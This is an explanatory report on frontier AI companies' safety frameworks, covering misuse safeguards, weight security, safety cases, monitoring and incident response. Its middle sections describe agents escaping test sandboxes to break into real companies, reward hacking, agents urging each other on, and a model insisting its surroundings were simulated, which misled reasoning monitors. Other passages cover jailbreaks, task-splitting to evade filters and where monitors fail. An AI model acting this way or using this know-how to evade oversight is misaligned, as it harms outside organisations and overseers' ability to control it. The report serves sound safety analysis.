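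Anthropic chose broad biology safeguards because it was much less sure than with earlier models that the new one was below its threshold for new weapons. In one test, models of this class did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. This skill is useful in medicine but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Instead, Anthropic released the model with nearly all biology blocked, so that people could use it for other work in the meantime.

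On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

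The reasons for the order remain partly unclear. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reports that the letter, which Reuters obtained, cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The government hadn't published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

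Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

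The dispute was largely about how serious one jailbreak was, and developers and governments had no common way to measure that. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily attackers could discover it. Reviewers can raise the resulting score but not lower it.

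This would help staff decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but comparing jailbreaks with existing tools can hide growing danger. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then but would reasonably score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. But if rival models keep getting better at hacking, new jailbreaks will also score lower, even as attackers' total abilities grow. As with marginal risk, companies should report the absolute danger too.

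Anthropic has since narrowed its safeguards. In August it cut the number of biology requests redirected to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. It still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. In September it allowed Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code but not to write exploits, and the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted the average coding session about 60% less often. This division fits Epoch AI's evidence well, since the new models' clear gains were in exploits. The September system card reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

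### Protecting the weights

These safeguards all depend on users accessing the model through the company. Someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without the classifiers or account checks, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so anyone who stole the restricted public model would also have the unrestricted one.

An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. A model released without safeguards would cause 100 units of harm a year, and safeguards stop 99% of it, leaving 1. The chance of theft is 5% a year, and a theft would cause the full 100 units. The expected harm is:

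0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95

Improving the classifiers to stop 99.9% of misuse would reduce the total only to about 5.1, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it to about 3.5. A company with good classifiers and ordinary security should therefore spend its next dollar on security.

The most common scale for this comes from RAND, an American research organisation. It has five levels, based on the strongest attacker that the security should be able to stop:

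1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. Criminal syndicates and company insiders
4. Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations

Google DeepMind ties RAND security levels to its capability thresholds and explains its choices. For example, it argues that someone who stole a model capable of speeding up AI research could use it to build even more powerful models. Stelling and colleagues found that only one other company among the twelve they studied had set any measurable security target. G42 wants it to be "highly unlikely" that even a state-sponsored group could get the weights of its most dangerous models. Meta lets only a small number of experts access its most dangerous models.

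OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework lists security measures, including encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that more than one person must approve access. These are sensible, but readers can't tell from the list which attackers they would stop. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's earlier framework only 10% for stating how much security is enough. As of July 2026, Anthropic's policy only recommends security against well-resourced attackers for the most advanced models.

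A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation attempts, and when a request to Fable 5 looks like one, it is passed to a weaker model.

### Publishing the weights

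Some developers deliberately publish their weights, which lets researchers study the model closely, companies run it without sending private data to anyone, and people in poorer countries adapt it to their own needs. Open weights also make users less dependent on a single supplier or government. Nobody can shut off a model that people have already downloaded, whereas the defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it overnight when Anthropic shut it off in June.

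The same permanence is the main objection to publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If testers later find that the model can do more than its developer thought, the developer can't add a classifier, ban an abuser or withdraw the copies. A company that keeps the weights private can still publish them later, which favours waiting when the evidence is unclear.

Supporters of open release reply that a model adds little danger if attackers already have something similar. This is sometimes true. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But the argument has to be judged separately for each ability, and it is much weaker for writing exploits, where Mythos Preview was well ahead of earlier models.

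The hospital example, with 100 attempts a year and a tolerance of 0.01 added attacks, shows how strict the test should be. If the company releases the model's weights, it should assume that its safeguards stop nothing. To stay within the tolerance, the model could then raise the success rate by at most 0.01 ÷ 100, or 0.01 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.11%. The same company could offer a much more capable model through its own servers, where safeguards would stop most of the added attacks.

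A developer should therefore test a version of the model retrained to stop refusing harmful requests before deciding on open release, and should leave a safety margin for better tools and methods that users will develop later. DeepSeek does part of this by testing without its server-side filters. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 gave the company time to strengthen safeguards, but users can remove safeguards built into the weights. A delay is more useful if defenders get the model during that time and use it to find and fix flaws.

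### Which companies specify their safeguards in advance

A company that chooses its safeguards after a model crosses a threshold will be under pressure to decide that the ones it already has are enough. Stelling and colleagues therefore checked whether companies had specified safeguards beforehand and offered evidence that they would work. The table shows their findings for frameworks that predate the revisions of February 2026 and later.

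| Company | Security of the weights | Safeguards against misuse | Evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed for the safety level then in general use, outcomes only for the next | Same | Tests of both, outside security audits planned |
| OpenAI | Detailed for High, not for Critical | "Potential" safeguards for High | Independent security audits for High, list of possible safeguard tests |
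| Google DeepMind | RAND levels | Measures it "may include" | Tests of security, internal review of safeguards |
| G42 | Goals for each level of danger | Detailed for three of its four levels | Outside checks optional |
| Amazon | Nearly three pages of detail | Listed, but not by level of danger | Mathematical proof for some security measures |
| Microsoft | Measures tied to capability | Listed, but not by level of danger | Repeats capability tests with safeguards on |
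| Meta | Limits on access, little other detail | Listed, but not by level of danger | Stress tests for models it doesn't plan to release |
| xAI | "Appropriate" standards, no detail | Listed, but not by level of danger | Little or none |

Amazon scored highest for security measures, at 74%, followed by Microsoft at 49%. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40%, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver 0%. Amazon's lead is unsurprising because it already sells secure computing to other companies and could describe systems it had in place. For safeguards against misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top score of 40%, and the other nine scored between 10% and 30%.

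Even the leading companies described safeguards in detail for their existing models but much more vaguely for the next level of danger. This is partly because nobody knows exactly which classifier will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. A company can still commit to a result without choosing the method, for example by promising not to release a model until an expert team with two weeks of access has tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak. No company in the study had set a clear numerical target for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

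The published evidence improved in 2026, at least at Anthropic. Outsiders can learn far more about the strength of safeguards from the figures for Fable 5 than from any framework in the study, and those figures include an unfavorable finding, the AI Security Institute's progress. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found in July that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so even good test results might not affect whether it releases a model.

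Anthropic still chose which figures to publish. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A company could easily fix this by agreeing, before testing starts, that the testers may publish how long they had, what access they got and whether they broke the safeguards, but not how they broke them.

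## Safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model itself

Filters and account checks are designed to stop people outside the company from causing harm. But a model can also cause harm without being asked to, during training, testing or internal deployment, before any customer has access. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during AI development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them.

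A decision about release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm, because by then the company has already run the model many thousands of times. The usual safeguards are also often missing during those runs. To measure how well a model can hack, testers switch off the filters that would block hacking and tell the model to break into something. They do this with new models, which the company knows least about. In 2026, tests like these led to break-ins at real companies.

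### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. Each agent, or running copy of a model, was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. But agents got online, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this.

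The agents were looking for answers to the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Some agents recognised the activity as unethical and withdrew. One hesitated to attack a real company but continued after another agent told it to go ahead.

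OpenAI had tested the sandbox and expected it to contain the agents. In August, it explained that it had judged internal coding agents and its largest training runs to be the greatest danger, so it had concentrated its monitors there and left these evaluations unmonitored. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because during the investigation OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour.

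Better monitors might not have been enough, since staff had already missed several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff repaired it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were online again the next day.

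The leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. They treated the event only as a security fault to repair, when it was also evidence about how the model behaved. OpenAI did not detect the wider activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI has since paused some training, isolated its riskier research more strictly, required monitoring whenever a sufficiently capable model uses tools in training or tests, and set clearer rules on who can stop a run. It is also expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, so that they have an alternative to looking for a workaround.

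Ordinary internal use has also exposed gaps in testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group of staff tried out a model built for long tasks and saw failures that the existing pre-release tests hadn't caught. The company suspended access until it had added new tests and monitoring.

### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth, which its first search had missed. It found the missing transcripts while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

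| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept stating that its surroundings were simulated |
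| Internal research model | Broke into a company's online application | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |

All four happened in tests that the security firm Irregular built. Anthropic believed that the tests had no internet connection and told the models so, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left one open. Neither company had checked the connection carefully enough, and real-time monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of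 the test environment.

Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It has asked outside testers to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may lead the model to conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the exercise.

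Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

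In July, the internal research model had seemed an encouraging exception because it stopped the attack by itself. When Anthropic reran the case from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the one good outcome was very weak evidence of how it usually behaved.

A separate case makes the operational explanation look even less complete. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't have been the cause.

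Meta and Google had incidents too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists Meta among the companies whose models reached real organisations during evaluations. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reported in September 2026 that Google's model had done the same. Neither company appears to have published an account as detailed as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Outsiders therefore can't tell what staff had assumed, which safeguard was missing or whether the company has fixed it, and other developers can't learn much from the mistakes.

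OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that the models in these incidents were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that a customer's chatbot will start hacking companies, but good evidence about internal risk, because companies will keep needing to test new models with safeguards removed.

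### What a developer can offer as evidence

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it isn't able to do the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to make this argument about hacking. For a weak model it is the best argument, because it holds whatever the model tries to do. It fails once the model succeeds in tests. OpenAI can no longer use it to argue that its best models couldn't break out of a sandbox, and the company expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

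The developer of a capable model can argue that the model's surroundings contain it. Sandboxes and narrow permissions limit what the model can reach, and monitors give staff a chance to intervene. Researchers call this a control argument, and the best evidence for it comes from serious attempts to break the containment. In October OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Such deliberate testing is much better than discovering flaws by accident, but the next model may find flaws that the current ones missed, so each generation needs new evidence.

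Containment also limits useful work. A model sealed off from every network can solve practice problems, but it can't run experiments on company computers or repair the code there. Claude couldn't lead as much of Anthropic's research as it does without wide access. As models become more useful, companies have a reason to loosen containment while the models are also getting better at defeating it.

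The remaining argument, usually called an alignment argument, is that the developer can trust the model's behaviour. Developers must rely on it more as the other two arguments weaken, but its evidence is the least reliable. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how severely misaligned Mythos 5 was. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows whether they would behave better or worse in a real situation.

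Flaws in training can undermine this evidence further. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to overhaul the system, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating or having no solution.

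To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models didn't behave as badly in the same hacking simulations. This is fairly strong evidence that better training tasks help, although the experiment used a far higher concentration of such tasks than normal training.

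Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor even when the model wasn't trained to hide anything. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation misled them. A monitor that checked only the model's actions and network traffic would be harder to mislead.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

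A safety case combines these arguments to support one overall claim, which applies only in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A case for the public version of a model, with all its filters, doesn't cover the same model in a hacking test with the filters off. The company needs separate cases for training, tests and internal use.

As an invented example, suppose a company plans 100,000 test runs. Tests suggest that the model will try to leave its sandbox in one run out of 1,000, and that containment stops 99% of attempts. The company should expect 100 attempts and one escape. If monitors catch nine out of ten escapes before they do damage, the expected number of harmful escapes is 0.1, which the company can compare with its risk tolerance. A reviewer can challenge each of the three rates separately.

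However, the calculation assumes that each run is independent. If one agent escapes and leaves instructions for the others, containment may fail in nearly all of the remaining attempts, so the company could face dozens of escapes instead of one. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries in this way. The monitoring figure might also fall sharply if the agents shared a way of avoiding notice. Safety cases for AI agents should therefore include the worst result that could follow from a single agent's success, as well as the average.

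Safety engineers avoid some of these mistakes by first deciding what counts as part of the system. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that if the boundary is too small, some risks the designer is responsible for are left out and never addressed. A safety case about one OpenAI agent in one sandbox could have looked sound and still missed the shared service that linked it to other agents. Long thinks that engineers who apply these methods to highly capable AI soon run into unsolved scientific problems about how such systems work.

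Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on ad hoc judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could carry on as before with official approval. He also warns that if a bad test result could stop a company's work, the company would have less reason to run tests in which its models might misbehave.

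His first point is right about models that need wide access, because the case for them eventually depends on trusting their behaviour. It is less convincing for a single training run on computers with no outside connection, where a reviewer can inspect the network, attack the sandbox and time the shutdown. Safety cases are worth writing even where they fail, because a company that has to write down its argument will find it harder to overlook a gap, but there is a danger of treating the finished document as proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments support a network of outside organisations, which could help by providing reviewers who don't work for the company.

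### What the developers have written

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's governance framework covered internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks from models getting round human oversight. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

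The documents must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to a Chinese-language summary by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must reply. If someone finds a new flaw that could invalidate the argument, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. This improves on the handling of the June alert, when staff could identify the activity and still let the test continue.

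In November OpenAI described its safeguards stage by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains models offline, halts work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35-second limit is a key control indicator because an auditor could give the order and time the result. OpenAI hasn't given a comparable figure for how often its monitors fail to detect that a model has reached the internet.

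Anthropic makes its argument in its risk reports. Its April update on alignment risk and its August report describe how it monitors coding agents inside the company, and the August report also covers sandboxes, classifiers for the most independent agents, and automated reviews of changes to infrastructure code. Anthropic acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The public can read Anthropic's reasoning and notice such a gap. OpenAI plans to show its safety documents to internal oversight bodies and auditors, and to publish the findings of serious investigations, but it doesn't appear to have promised to publish the documents themselves.

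In 2025 Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against loss of control. It said that more research was needed on what to do once models can reason in ways that nobody can monitor. It also extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its most advanced AI research thresholds. The company thereby recognised that a model can be dangerous before release, but the trigger is narrow, because a model could be good enough at hacking to escape a test long before it could automate research.

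Under its framework, Meta looks for two failures, one in which staff can no longer judge a model before deployment and one in which they can no longer monitor it in use. These match the incidents of 2026 surprisingly well, except that the incidents happened during testing. Meta could make the framework more useful by also looking for both failures during training and evaluations and naming the safeguards that each failure would require.

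The other companies offer much less. xAI limits how often a model may lie, but that is weak evidence of whether the model would leave a sandbox. DeepSeek's strictest known requirement applies to releasing weights, not to training or testing. Cohere left this risk out, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral appear to have made no public commitments on it.

Stelling and colleagues found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the twelve frameworks they studied. Most companies described open research directions instead. This no longer fairly describes practice at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both now block or stop some dangerous actions automatically and have changed how they isolate and monitor their tests. But nearly all of the firm progress is in containment and monitoring, and it came after models had broken into other companies' systems. The evidence for trusting a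 model's behaviour is still mostly at the research stage.

OpenAI has also put most of its new commitments in blog posts. In September it was still working on a framework for its training guidelines. Fines under SB 53 are for breaking a published framework, so OpenAI could probably drop a safeguard that appears only in a blog post without being fined.

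## Monitoring models in use and responding to incidents

A model that passed its tests before release can become more dangerous afterwards, and its safeguards can weaken. Developers therefore have to keep measuring how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work for as long as anyone, including their own staff, uses it. They also have to decide in advance who will respond to an alert, who can stop the model and who outside the company needs to know.

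### What monitoring has to catch

| Problem | Example | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | A criminal group spreads its work on ransomware over several accounts | Accounts banned for serious misuse, and how long each was active first |
| Unauthorised actions by the model | A coding agent sends company data to an outside server | Confirmed cases per million agent sessions |
| Weakening safeguards | A new jailbreak gets past a filter | Share of staged attacks that the safeguards stop, measured every month |
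| New tools or techniques | New software lets an old model carry out longer attacks | The old model's score on capability tests, rerun with the best current tools |

The first two indicators are easy to misread. If a company bans fewer accounts this month, criminals may be using the model less or hiding their use better. Staff can find out which by posing as attackers and counting how often the monitors catch them.

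Monitors can also become less effective. Many of them read the model's written reasoning, and cheating is much easier to catch when the model writes down its plan. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra's system card describes a substantial decline in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. A company should treat such a decline as the partial loss of a safeguard.

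Some problems won't fit any indicator because nobody has thought of them yet. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to detect from users' responses that a model has done something wrong, and to work out what it was. This could reveal, for example, that a coding agent had started deleting people's files. It is less likely to reveal damage that users don't notice, or misuse they have no reason to complain about, such as getting help with ransomware.

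### From cheap checks to costly review

Using a second model of similar ability to check all of a model's traffic could double the cost of running the first, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Activation probes add almost nothing to the cost because they are small classifiers applied to numbers the model has already computed while producing its answer. A company can run them on all traffic and use the expensive checks only on what they flag.

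OpenAI described a system for monitoring its models in August 2026. Probes check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each stage. The investigators examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. By October the system had four automated layers followed by human review (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

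OpenAI said monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model on the work being monitored (inference). If a full review takes as much computing power as the original work, that is enough to review about one case in five. OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The total computing power used for monitoring could therefore be small, since a company that monitored a tenth of its inference at this rate would use only 2% as much compute for monitoring as for inference.

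OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity". An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after detection. The target also doesn't limit how long a problem can go undetected.

A case on 20 September showed that a developer can take longer to stop an incident than to detect it. A research agent used a flaw in the network settings of its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If staff had treated it as one of the most serious alerts, they should have paused the work within half an hour.

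OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop system of the same name, which the company announced in November for its research computers. When monitors or staff decide to stop a job, its identification number goes to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission and reject the request if it doesn't. This works even if the researcher who wrote the job's software didn't include a way to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the system also rejects all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. Control Room covers all research on frontier models, while OpenAI's public services have their own emergency arrangements.

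Control Room solves the problem of carrying out a stop order, since output ends at most 35 seconds after the order, but it can't make people give the order sooner. For each serious alert, OpenAI should report the time between the first suspicious action and the stop, because the model could do damage during that time.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 200,000 agent runs a day and 5 of them are dangerous. Its probes, which take little compute, flag 98% of the dangerous runs and 2% of the ordinary ones. That is an average of 4.9 dangerous runs and about 4,000 ordinary ones a day. A stronger model then reviews the flagged runs and sends some to staff, who spend half an hour on each. The company can set this model to be cautious and send more runs, or to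 be selective and send fewer.

| Reviewer's setting | Dangerous runs passed on | Ordinary runs passed on | Alerts a day | Staff time a day | Dangerous runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 3% | About 125 | 62 hours | One every three days |
| Selective | 80% | 0.3% | About 16 | 8 hours | About one a day |

The cautious setting needs about eight people working full days, and only one alert in 27 is real. Staff who have dismissed 26 false alarms may well dismiss a real one too. The selective setting needs one person and its alerts are worth taking seriously, but it misses three times as many dangerous runs.

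A company can partly avoid this trade-off by choosing a first response that does little harm. Pausing a training job for an hour wastes some computing time, so it makes sense to pause automatically and investigate afterwards. OpenAI now does this when a research model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But cutting off a hospital that relies on the model could hurt people, so a person should usually review the alert first.

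The number of missed cases is also hard to measure. If staff checked 3,000 randomly chosen runs that the monitors had passed and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such runs were dangerous. In the example, the monitors could still be missing up to 200 dangerous runs a day, although the true figure is about one. Random audits are therefore useful for finding common failures but provide little information about rare ones.

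OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. Recorded incidents are the easiest test to pass because engineers already know what to look for. Staged attacks are better for measuring the share of attacks a monitor catches, because the tester knows how many there were. Companies should publish that share for attacks the monitoring team had never seen.

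### Who monitors internal use

Before summer 2026, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, so it missed the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any plan that puts monitors only where staff expect trouble has this weakness, because staff know least about a new model.

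OpenAI has since replaced much of that judgement with fixed rules. In August it began requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, with security staff ready to interrupt it (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By November OpenAI was monitoring all output from frontier models in research, all internal use involving tools and most use by customers.

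The risks change when staff start using a model for ordinary work. At OpenAI, the model can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Monitors at this stage look especially for a model copying data out or sending confidential information to the wrong place. Before a public release, staff review the alerts from internal use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. These alerts provide evidence from real work that staged tests cannot fully replace.

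Anthropic's internal monitoring similarly missed tests run by outside firms. Neither company appears to let an outsider continuously check that its monitors cover everything the company claims.

### Threat reports and privacy

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published threat reports, which describe how they found people misusing their models and how they responded. The best-known case comes from a report Anthropic published in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and Claude carried out most of the operation. The attackors split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. A filter that checks each request separately will have difficulty detecting this, so monitoring systems also need to link requests over time and across accounts.

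OpenAI uses AI agents and human investigators to look, after the fact, for accounts involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation, and for cases in which the model itself misbehaved. Meta has mostly reported on fake accounts on its social networks rather than misuse of its models. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba appear to publish nothing comparable.

Threat reports help defenders recognise new methods, but they don't show how much misuse there is. The company picks the cases, and it naturally prefers those it handled well. It could also publish the number of serious cases it found, the median time before it acted and the share that outsiders discovered first, without showing attackers how to avoid detection.

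Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. To connect requests made over several weeks, a company has to keep records of them, and those records may include medical details or trade secrets. Some business customers have contracts under which OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and answers. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators may have nothing to examine later. Anthropic's Clio, a tool it described in 2024, is a compromise that groups summaries of conversations so that analysts see broad patterns instead of individual chats. It is better suited to finding new kinds of misuse than to tracking one careful attacker.

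For most customers, a company could reasonably keep records of use for a short fixed period, let staff open them only after activity is flagged, and log each time they do. Customers who want no records kept should get less access to the most dangerous abilities, because the company has one fewer way to catch misuse.

### Reassessing models after release

Under its European commitments, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models. It also updates a report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance after further training, a risky new integration or a serious incident.

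OpenAI lists three situations in which it will consider the six-monthly update unnecessary:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the terms of the EU's Code of Practice.

The first exception is reasonable only if staff have recently tested the model with current tools, because otherwise they can't know that its capabilities haven't changed. The second could be a problem if the new model is delayed by several months, as happened to some of OpenAI's models in 2026. OpenAI could fix this by setting a date after which it must update the old report anyway.

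Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, about six months apart. Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral appear to have made no public commitment to reassess released models on a schedule.

Publishing a model's weights ends most monitoring. The developer can still watch people who use its own servers, but it can't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy. It would learn of misuse mainly from victims, security firms and the police. Retesting is the only kind of monitoring that still works for downloaded copies, since the developer has the weights too. If a retest shows that new tools have made the model dangerous, the developer can at least warn the people most likely to be attacked. Developers who publish weights should commit to a retesting schedule, but none of the large ones appears to have done so.

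### Who responds to an incident

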